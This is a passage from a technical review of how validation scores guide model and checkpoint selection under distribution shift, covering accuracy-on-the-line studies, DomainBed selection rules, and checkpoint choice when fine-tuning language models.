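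The trend was hard to see because the in-distribution scores covered a narrow range. So the researchers trained more last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each group's members to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range, and the downward trend became obvious. In some plots the trend rose before it fell, which suggests that accuracy at the new hospital improves up to a point and then drops as the model fits the training hospitals more closely.

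The way researchers choose models for a study can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends became a vertical line, as in an earlier large study that had reported no trade-off. A similar problem arises when researchers first tune every model for in-distribution accuracy. They discard any model that is more robust but less accurate in distribution, so they can't test whether there is a trade-off.

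Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, in which a photograph's background usually matches the type of bird. The epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy often did not have the best accuracy under shift, and they conclude that in-distribution validation is poorly suited there to both early stopping and choosing between models. In published results on language tasks, they noticed an inverse pattern on three natural language inference benchmarks, where the shifts are severe, and a positive one on question answering, where the shifts are milder.

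This shows that the stronger version occurs with real data. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how often, and their clearest plots depend on a training method that ordinary pipelines don't use.

Label noise is one factor that can weaken or reverse the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together even though this shortcut was available. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained models until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, the correlation became negative. It stayed positive but was weaker among models that had not fully memorized the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularization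 or smaller size.

The proposed explanation is that the features that determine the true label can't account for the wrong labels. A model that memorizes wrong labels has to put weight on irrelevant features, and a shift in those features then changes its answers. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 irrelevant ones and noisy labels, more training data improved in-distribution accuracy but reduced accuracy under shift, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. Human preference labels are noisy too, so the number of training passes over them could affect whether a model's validation score predicts its accuracy under shift. However, the corruption in the satellite experiment was extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how much noise a preference dataset would need to produce the same effect.

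### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question what the line is evidence of in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited show the line. The audited benchmarks came from the WILDS collection and from DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

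Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of the problem in a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would also score well on a test set from another hospital where treated patients have tubes, and its failure would appear only with untreated patients.

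The argument limits what Miller and colleagues' results can show, but it doesn't establish how often deployed models meet shifts that make shortcuts fail. If a good benchmark is defined as one in which shortcuts fail, we would expect such benchmarks not to show the linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. The many natural shifts that do show a clean linear relationship are some evidence that milder shifts are common.

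Average accuracy can hide the inputs on which shortcuts fail. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing shifted test sets for large subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They used some models to find each subset and different ones to check it. Across all 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. The models with higher validation scores therefore did better overall only because of the remaining 23% of the images.

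Subsets of this kind were much smaller in some datasets. In a dataset of sketches, the largest covered 6% of the examples. In a dataset of online comments, which language models from BERT to GPT-2 classified as toxic or non-toxic, the largest covered about half. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the searches had not simply collected hard or mislabelled cases.

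The researchers searched for the worst subsets, so the negative correlations don't describe what a typical user would encounter. It is hard to say what the examples in these subsets have in common. One group of lung conditions made up 68% of the X-ray subset, modestly more than the 61% in the full set. Vision-language models not trained on these tasks kept positive correlations, between 0.62 and 1.00, on the weakest subset for each of five datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because neither set of images was clearly in distribution for those models.

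### Checking for the line without labels

Plotting the line requires correct labels for the shifted data, which developers often lack. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer and can be measured without labels. The paper reports that, across more than 20 benchmarks, when accuracy lay on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17, both lines fit poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

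The method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on in-distribution validation inputs and on unlabelled shifted inputs.
2. Fit a line to the rescaled agreements. If the fit is poor, in-distribution accuracy is probably a poor guide to this shift.
3. If the fit is good, put each model's validation accuracy into the equation of the line to estimate its accuracy after the shift.

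For CIFAR-10.1, another new test set for CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% validation accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, which the line maps to 1.205, a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

A refined version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others, and needs at least three models. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the shifts where the linear relationship held, and about 5 points on the two where it didn't. Checkpoints from a single training run can serve as the set of models. Average errors were then 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. Developers who already save checkpoints could therefore run this check with little extra compute.

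Errors this large make the method unreliable for ranking candidates that differ by a point or two, so it is better suited to deciding whether to trust validation scores. It also depends on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed but did not prove, and that held only for neural networks. If every candidate relied on the same shortcut, they could all still agree after the shift and all be wrong. *ODP Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy under shift, found that most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

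### When in-distribution selection is a reasonable default

In-distribution validation is a sensible way to choose when the candidates' scores differ by much more than the scatter around the line. Differences are often this large early in a hyperparameter search, when some learning rates have failed and some checkpoints are half trained. In-distribution validation is also safer for shifts that nobody designed to make the model fail, such as newer data of the same kind, provided that no feature useful in training becomes misleading. If the labels are noisy, developers should stop training before the model memorizes them.

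Developers can partly test whether this relationship holds for their own candidates by plotting in-distribution accuracy against accuracy under shift. The plot should include early checkpoints and weaker settings, because the final few models cover too narrow a range to reveal a trend. Important groups of inputs should be plotted separately. If developers have no labels for the shifted inputs, they can use agreement between classifiers as a rougher check, though it is less clear how to apply this to models that write long answers.

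For alignment, the validation score also has to measure the behaviour that developers care about. Miller and colleagues compared accuracy at one task on two sets of inputs. A similar linear relationship might hold between refusal rates on familiar and unfamiliar harmful requests. But these results give no reason to expect that the candidate with the best average in mathematics and coding will also refuse most reliably.

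## Selection rules compared on domain generalization benchmarks

Researchers who study domain generalization train a model on data from several domains and test it on another domain, from which it had no training data, not even unlabelled examples. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing. In PACS, a standard benchmark, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. These benchmarks are useful for comparing selection criteria because researchers can check each candidate's accuracy in the test domain afterwards and see how much less accurate the model chosen by a given criterion is than the best candidate.

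Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that earlier work was often careless about model selection. Some papers used heuristics that nobody had studied, and others didn't explain how they chose hyperparameters, so the researchers might have tuned them on the test data. A new training method could then look better only because its inventors had tuned it differently. More fundamentally, choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem that can't be solved without assumptions about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalization method without a selection rule as incomplete.

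### Three rules and their assumptions

The simplest rule is pooled training-domain validation. Developers set aside part of each training domain, pool these parts, and keep the candidate model with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. This is in-distribution validation, and it makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.

In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, developers train one model per training domain for each hyperparameter setting, holding that domain out and testing the model on it. They choose the setting with the best average result and retrain on all the training domains. The assumption is that training and test domains come from the same wider population of domains, so success on a held-out domain predicts success on a new one. The sample size for this rule is the number of held-out domains, which is usually very small, regardless of how many images each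 domain contains.

In test-domain oracle selection, researchers choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better selection rule could improve accuracy. They limited oracle selection to 20 queries per method, one for the final checkpoint of each hyperparameter setting, so its results can understate what good selection would achieve.

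For a language model, the domains might be languages or kinds of harmful request. To use leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, developers would leave one kind of request out of training, such as requests about weapons, and check how the model handled it. They would then repeat this for every other kind.

### Results on DomainBed

The July 2020 version of DomainBed covers seven image datasets and nine training methods. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

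The table shows accuracy in unseen domains, in percent, for two of the methods. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. The figures come from the July 2020 version. The column without Colored MNIST averages that version's results for the other six datasets.

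| Selection rule | ERM, all seven datasets | ERM, without Colored MNIST | ERM, Colored MNIST only | IRM, Colored MNIST only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training-domain validation | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain oracle | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Pooled validation gave a higher average than leave-one-domain-out validation for all nine methods. For ERM the lead was 3.2 points, but about four-fifths of it came from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the lead averaged only 0.8 points.

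The oracle's advantage over pooled validation on those six datasets is also modest, at 1.2 points. Most of it comes from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs in which each domain is a different camera location. The oracle raised ERM's accuracy there from 47.2% to 52.7%. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, the oracle did slightly worse than pooled validation (67.1% against 67.5%), perhaps because of the limit on queries.

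Under each of the three rules, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen methods for the version of the paper published in 2021 and found the same. In-distribution validation therefore looks like a reasonable default on most of these datasets. It finds candidates nearly as good as the oracle's, and most of the accuracy that models still lose in a new domain is lost by all the available candidates.

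### Why Colored MNIST is different

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours. Colour correlates strongly with the label, but the correlation reverses between domains. Suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third, while the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time in all three. Developers train on the first two domains and test on the third.

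A model that uses only colour scores 85% in pooled validation, and one that uses only shape scores 75%. Developers therefore keep the colour model, which scores 10% in the test domain, where the shape model scores 75%. Leave-one-domain-out validation also favours the colour model, because a colour model trained on either training domain does well on the other, so its average is again 85%. This is the stronger version of the worry, in which the brittle model has the better validation score, and only the oracle avoids it among the three rules.

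On the real Colored MNIST dataset, ERM with leave-one-domain-out selection reached only 34.2% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the dataset has just three domains. When one is the test domain and another is held out for validation, each model trains on a single domain, and nothing in that domain shows that colour is unreliable. If the colours are reversed in the held-out domain, a model that has learned nothing scores 50% and a model that has learned to use colour scores far less, so the rule favours settings under which training fails.

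With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM on Colored MNIST by 11.7 points, but with pooled validation the two methods are practically equal. IRM's hyperparameter search produced good candidates, but in-distribution validation did not select them. Reporting only oracle results would therefore suggest that IRM solves the problem, even though a developer without data from the test domain would get almost no benefit from it.

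In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of shift that help explain the contrast between datasets. In a diversity shift, the test data have features that never appeared in training, such as a new drawing style. In a correlation shift, the same features appear in the training and test data, but their relation to the label changes. The researchers estimated both shifts for many datasets and found that most show mainly one kind. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST. DomainBed's average therefore mostly measures performance under diversity shift.

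Correlation shift is easy to imagine in alignment. If nearly all the harmful requests in the training data contain alarming words and nearly all the harmless ones don't, a model could learn to refuse whenever it meets those words. It would score well on held-out requests of the same kind, but it would comply with a harmful request in bland language and refuse a harmless question about a crime novel. DomainBed's reassuring average is weak evidence about such a case.

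### No rule works for every shift

Even a cleverer rule than those that failed on Colored MNIST could miss the best candidate if it still used only the training domains. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, where they call the training domains the source and the test domain the target. Suppose a training run has saved two checkpoints, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, that give different answers to at least one input $x$. If the target distribution can be anything, no rule that uses only source data always selects a checkpoint with the highest target accuracy.

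The proof needs only two imaginary target domains, each of which consists of the single input $x$:

1. In one domain, the correct label for $x$ is the answer that $\theta_a$ gives. Every checkpoint that gives this answer has 100% accuracy, and every other checkpoint has 0%.
2. In the other domain, the correct label is the answer that $\theta_b$ gives, so the best checkpoints are those that agree with $\theta_b$.
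3. No checkpoint is among the best in both domains, because it can give only one answer to $x$.
4. The source data are identical in both cases. A rule that uses nothing else must make the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in at least one of them.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. The probabilities of picking a correct checkpoint in the two domains add up to at most 1, so in at least one domain that probability is 50% or less.

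This result applies to every source-only rule, including the one that Liu and colleagues propose. But it depends on allowing any target distribution, however strange, and it doesn't show that source data are useless for the shifts that models actually meet. The same paper gives a condition under which the source ranking does carry over. Write the target performance of a checkpoint as

$$U_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \psi\big(U_{\text{source}}(\theta)\big) + \varepsilon(\theta),$$

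where $\psi$ is an increasing function and $\varepsilon$ is whatever it leaves unexplained. If checkpoint $i$ has the higher source performance, it is also better in the target domain whenever

$$\psi\big(U_{\text{source}}(\theta_i)\big) - \psi\big(U_{\text{source}}(\theta_j)\big) > \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is the largest difference in $\varepsilon$ between any two checkpoints. Accuracy-on-the-line is the favourable case, in which $\varepsilon$ is small. Even then, the condition fails for near-ties, because the left side shrinks towards zero as the source scores converge. Developers also can't check the condition without target data, since both $\psi$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on the target.

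### Accuracy first, then calibration

Liu and colleagues accept that source accuracy can't separate near-ties, so they choose among them using validation loss and calibration error, both measured on source data. Calibration error is the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct.

Their rule keeps every checkpoint whose source accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the best in the run. It then rescales loss and calibration error across these checkpoints, each from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A checkpoint's score is the larger of its two rescaled values, and developers select the checkpoint with the lowest score. Suppose three checkpoints qualify, with losses of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.52 and calibration errors of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0. The rescaled losses are 1, 0 and 0.2, and the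 rescaled calibration errors are 1, 0.6 and 0. The scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so developers select the third checkpoint, although the second has a lower loss.

The researchers chose the 0.5-point tolerance and the measures using PACS, then tested the rule on 360 training runs, each with 51 checkpoints, on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The table shows the average change in the target domain compared with choosing the checkpoint with the best source accuracy.

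| Measure in the target domain | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| Calibration error of the top answer, times 100 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Calibration error by class, times 100 | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Loss, in nats | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

Calibration and loss improved slightly, but the change in accuracy may have been zero. On Terra Incognita, the checkpoints with the best source accuracy averaged 84.1% in the source domains and 42.7% in the target domain, so the rule recovered almost none of the accuracy lost under the shift.

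A small average change can also hide large changes in single runs. Over all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the rule lowered target accuracy in 118, and by at least one point in 76 of those. The tolerance limits only the loss of source accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well source accuracy ranked the checkpoints that passed the filter. Its average rank correlation with target accuracy was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita, so source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy among checkpoints that nearly tie on it. The combined score's source and target values had a rank correlation of 0.51 on Office-Home, but only about 0.1 on the other two datasets.

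The accuracy filter is essential when ranking checkpoints by calibration error. When the researchers ranked all Office-Home checkpoints by calibration error alone, they selected the untrained starting checkpoint in about 95% of runs, and target accuracy fell to around 2%. An untrained classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over the many classes, so it is well calibrated because it is nearly always wrong and has very low confidence. Selecting by loss alone avoided this collapse and gave 60.4% target accuracy, compared with 60.9% when selecting by source accuracy.

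Selecting for alignment can fail in the same way. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, so developers who select models by such a test also need a minimum standard of usefulness.

Developers may also be able to get most of the calibration benefit with less effort through temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished classifier's confidence with a single number and leaves its answers unchanged. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by each rule and then fitted this number on source data. The two sets of checkpoints had almost the same calibration error for the top answer, and those chosen by the new rule had slightly higher loss than those chosen by plain source accuracy.

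### Evidence for and against other criteria

Several researchers have proposed criteria that use the differences between training domains. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that validation accuracy alone tends to favour models that have overfitted the training domains. They look for high validation accuracy together with low variation. For a feature $\phi$, a number that the network computes from the input, the variation is

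$$\mathcal{V}(\phi) = \max_{y}\, \sup_{e,e'}\, \rho\big(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\big),$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are training domains, $y$ is a label and $\rho$ is a distance between distributions. Variation is low when a feature behaves in the same way in every training domain for examples with the same label. The underlying assumption is that an informative feature with low variation in the training domains will stay stable in new ones. Ye and colleagues report that their criterion selected models with higher accuracy in unseen domains than the baseline criteria did.

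In the example with coloured digits, this criterion would penalize colour, which matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. The penalty would outweigh colour's 10-point lead in accuracy only if developers gave variation enough weight. If colour were equally reliable in both training domains, its variation would be zero and the criterion would not penalize it. Nothing in the training data would then show whether the task is to recognize digits or colours. Ye and colleagues describe a similar case, with red and blue backgrounds, and class it as unlearnable.

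The inverse correlations that Teney and colleagues found in 2022 also count against in-distribution validation.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, found evidence in favour of in-distribution validation. They tested whether image models could recognize new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. Using more than 3,600 training runs, they compared ordinary in-distribution validation with validation on one combination held out of training. Checkpoints selected by in-distribution validation fell an average of 9.26 points short of the best test accuracy reached in the same run, compared with 9.97 points for those selected using the held-out combination.

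The difference between the two criteria is small, and much smaller than the gap between either one and the best checkpoint. In-distribution validation can hardly have been informative on several of the datasets, because nearly every model scored 100%. The held-out combination probably did badly because performance on one combination is a poor guide to performance on the others. On one dataset of simple shapes, DenseNet-201 averaged 80.9% on the held-out combination but 25.3% on the test combinations, while ConvNeXt-small averaged about 69% on both. Choosing between these two architectures by held-out score would have selected the one that did much worse on the test combinations.

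This result shows that selecting models by a test on one narrow distribution shift can be worse than not testing under shift at all when the real shift is broader. Developers who hold out one kind of harmful request and select on it could make the same mistake. Other tests under distribution shift could still be useful for selection.

Leave-one-domain-out selection uses several shifts instead of one, and Liu and colleagues tested it again on Office-Home and Terra Incognita with two training methods. In all four combinations of dataset and method, the checkpoints it selected were 0.03 to 0.6 points less accurate on the target domain than those selected by source accuracy alone, but their calibration error was 1.3 to 3.8 points lower, and their loss was lower too. The held-out domains helped identify checkpoints that were less overconfident in a new domain. That might justify the extra training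 runs for developers who use a model's confidence to decide when to ask a human.

Checkpoints can also be selected by signs of robustness in their internal representations. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) uses these representations to link each source example to its nearest neighbours of the same class, then scores the shape of the resulting graphs, for instance by how fragmented they are. Lower scores are meant to indicate more robust checkpoints. On CIFAR-10.1, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.945, and the top-ranked checkpoint was the most accurate.

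The evidence is too weak to recommend the score. The main result comes from 21 checkpoints of a single training run, and the score and the accuracy could both follow the progress of training. The selection results include no comparison with source accuracy, the obvious alternative, and selecting by one simple component of the score gave an equally good checkpoint. On a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, Hazratian and colleagues found that one of their measures had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, which became −0.29 when they controlled for training epoch and validation accuracy. A more convincing test would use many runs and measure whether the score can rank checkpoints whose source accuracies are nearly equal.

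## Choosing checkpoints and learning rates in supervised fine-tuning

Choosing a validation score is harder for fine-tuned language models than for most image classifiers, because a language model writes long responses but its validation loss depends only on the probability it assigns to one reference response per prompt. One checkpoint can therefore have a worse validation loss than another and still write better responses to the same prompts. Developers have to decide which in-distribution score to use before asking how well it predicts behaviour under distribution shift.

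### Early departures from validation loss

OpenAI searched over learning rates and numbers of epochs for its InstructGPT models and chose among the resulting models by reward model score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes trying seven learning rates for each of the two smaller models and five for the largest. The reward model's score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

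Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *LIMA*, with far less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 prompts and responses. Perplexity (the exponential of the validation loss) rose on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, which normally means that a model is overfitting, but the responses were improving according to ChatGPT's grades. The researchers therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. The people who wrote these prompts had also written 200 of the training prompts, so this was still in-distribution validation, with human judgement in place of the loss.

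*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes an automated version. After each of 15 epochs, the model answered 100 held-out prompts, and the developers kept the checkpoint with the highest length-corrected win rate, which came from the eleventh epoch. Validation loss remains a natural choice for reward models, which don't generate text. For example, *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained a reward model for 94 steps and kept the checkpoint from step 80, where the loss was lowest.

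For agents, validation loss and development score can favor very different checkpoints. In 10 of 11 fine-tuning runs in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the best development score always came in the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the development score by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points (median 3.9).

Overconfidence is one likely reason. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on seven questions out of ten and 0.3 on the other three, where it prefers a wrong answer. It gets 70% right, with an average loss of 0.72 nats. A later checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. It gets 80% right, but its average loss is 0.96 nats, nearly all of it from the two questions it gets confidently wrong. Someone who sees only the top answers will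 prefer the later checkpoint.

### Generated answers, loss or the last checkpoint

Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint: taking the one with the lowest validation loss, taking the one that generated the most correct answers, and keeping the last one. Their models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and were mostly fine-tuned on a few thousand mathematics problems. Across 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32).

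They also tried a criterion they call checkpoint agreement, which needs no correct answers. For each validation question, they find the most common answer among the run's checkpoints. They then keep the checkpoint that gives these answers most often.

The table shows differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The mathematics results come from 60 runs with about 300 validation examples each. The commonsense results come from 12 new runs with 1,024 validation questions, and the researchers fixed their procedure for these runs before training.

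| Selection criterion | Mathematics, against lowest loss | Mathematics, against last checkpoint | Commonsense, against lowest loss | Commonsense, against last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct generated answers | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
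| Lowest validation loss | 0 | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | 0 | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

On average, both criteria based on generated answers beat validation loss, but neither clearly beats keeping the last checkpoint. Results varied considerably between configurations. Choosing by correct answers did better than keeping the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematical configurations and worse in the other 10.

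More validation data helped the criteria based on generated answers. Going from 32 examples to about 300 raised the test accuracy of checkpoints selected for the most correct answers by 0.32 points. In the commonsense runs, going from 32 questions to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points. In the mathematics runs, the same increase in data raised the accuracy of checkpoints selected by loss by only 0.05 points, with an interval that includes zero. This suggests that sampling noise did not cause the problem with loss in those runs.

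A further experiment, which used 12 of the existing runs and a larger validation set of 1,024 school mathematics problems, gave less clear results. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was only 0.10 points worse than the last one, and it was uncertain whether choosing by correct answers was better than choosing by loss. The last checkpoint may also have done well partly because the learning rate fell steadily during training. Runs that last much longer or end at a high learning rate could give a different result.

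### Same-item optimism

Chang and colleagues also measured how much a checkpoint's apparent lead depends on the questions used to choose it. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.34. They call the difference between the two leads same-item optimism.

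A rough calculation shows how luck alone could produce such a lead. Suppose a run has 11 equally accurate checkpoints, and any two of them differ on 10% of questions, with one right and the other wrong. On 660 questions, about half the size of the larger mathematics test, the luck in each checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2 \times 660}} \approx 0.0087,$$

or 0.87 percentage points. The highest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer would therefore lead the last checkpoint by about 1.4 points on average, although no checkpoint was better than any other.

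The large gaps between a run's best and worst checkpoints therefore overstate what developers can gain by choosing a checkpoint. The 3.9-point median loss in performance in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* may also be overstated, because the paper used the same development scores to pick the best checkpoints and to measure the loss. If developers chose a checkpoint for its low count of harmful responses on an alignment test, that count would understate how often the model responds harmfully, for the same reason.

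### Where lower loss goes with better responses

The case against validation loss is weaker when developers compare learning rates. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied four datasets from commercial customers. They fixed the base model, dataset and fine-tuning method, a combination they call a recipe, and varied the learning rate and batch size. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples.

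They then had GPT-5.5 grade the responses of 220 fine-tuned models on held-out prompts, using criteria developed with each customer. Within a recipe, models with lower validation loss tended to get higher grades. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across four combinations of model and method, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always got a higher grade. The strongest correlation came from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

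Loss was particularly useful for identifying bad settings. Of 1,008 planned runs on nine base models, 38 ended with a loss no better than the base model's, and all 38 used the highest learning rate. Good settings differed little in loss. Using one LoRA learning rate, 0.001, for every model raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each separately. The correlation between loss and grades also disappeared in two cases where eight runs covered only a narrow range of losses, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on near-ties.

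Loss was unreliable for choosing between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some datasets but received lower grades. The two families also tokenize text differently, so their per-token losses are not quite comparable.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether flatness could break ties between models with similar losses. A model is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss, and some earlier work had found that flatter models do better on new tasks. Within a recipe, flatness predicted grades less well than loss did, and in one of the four groups flatter models tended to get lower grades. Among pairs of models whose losses differed by less than 0.01 nats, flatness was at best a weak signal, with the flatter model getting the higher grade in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the group.

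The close relation between loss and grades may be partly due to how the training data were made. A model wrote each training response, an evaluator criticized it, and the model revised it until it passed. The fine-tuned models were later graded with the same evaluation. A low loss therefore meant that a model gave high probability to the kind of response the judge had already approved. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not independent of the training data. Ordinary demonstrations are noisier, and loss on them might track quality less well.

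### Settings across runs and points along a run

The two sets of results are compatible because one compares learning rates and the other, from Chang and colleagues, compares checkpoints within a run. In the learning-rate comparison, every model saw each example once. A high loss usually meant that the model had learned too little or that training had become unstable, and both problems also make responses worse. Most of Chang and colleagues' runs made about three passes through the training set (about 250 steps of 32 examples, from a set of roughly 2,700). During later passes, a model can become overconfident, and its loss can rise while its answers improve.

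The measures of quality also differ. Chang and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer matched the reference, regardless of its wording. A judge that grades the whole response is sensitive to more of what the loss measures. Neither study separates the effect of the measure from the effect of repeated passes, but O'Neill and colleagues found the same divergence with their own judge when they varied the number of epochs.

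That experiment used separate models trained for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose in every case, but grades on the trained task held steady or improved up to eight. A developer choosing by loss would stop at about two epochs, while one choosing by grades might well continue to eight.

The researchers also ran IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In about half of the cases, accuracy on it fell with more epochs, a decline that the grades did not show. For Qwen3-8B, with all its weights fine-tuned on a customer support task, accuracy fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. Across the study, most of the loss came from fine-tuning at all, but further epochs increased it.

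Choosing by validation loss would have preserved more of this ability, even though the loss doesn't measure it. Switching from loss to a better measure of task quality can therefore make a model less reliable on other inputs. Training on more varied examples may avoid some of this conflict. With two or three times as many fresh examples, validation loss fell, but IFEval accuracy still declined between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases.

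### Choosing a model for further training

Many fine-tuned models go on to reinforcement learning, so the best model to keep is the one that will perform best after that stage. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether scores after fine-tuning predict performance after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models in many ways, trained them further with rewards for correct mathematical answers, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores after fine-tuning accounted for 43% of the variation in final scores. Repeating the same examples for more epochs often raised the score after fine-tuning but reduced the gain from reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest examples often had a similar effect.

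A better predictor was Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ responses to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems:

$$\text{Pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn without replacement from the $n$ are all wrong. If 4 of 256 responses to a problem are correct, Pass@1 is 1.6%, but Pass@64 is 69%.

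Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally. Suppose model A always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem on 40% of its attempts. Model A has the higher Pass@1, 50% against 40%, but its Pass@64 is still 50%, while model B's is almost 100%. The reinforcement learning method that Kang and colleagues used learns from a problem only if at least one sampled response is correct, so model B has much more room to improve.

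The table gives rank correlations between each prediction and the final score after reinforcement learning.

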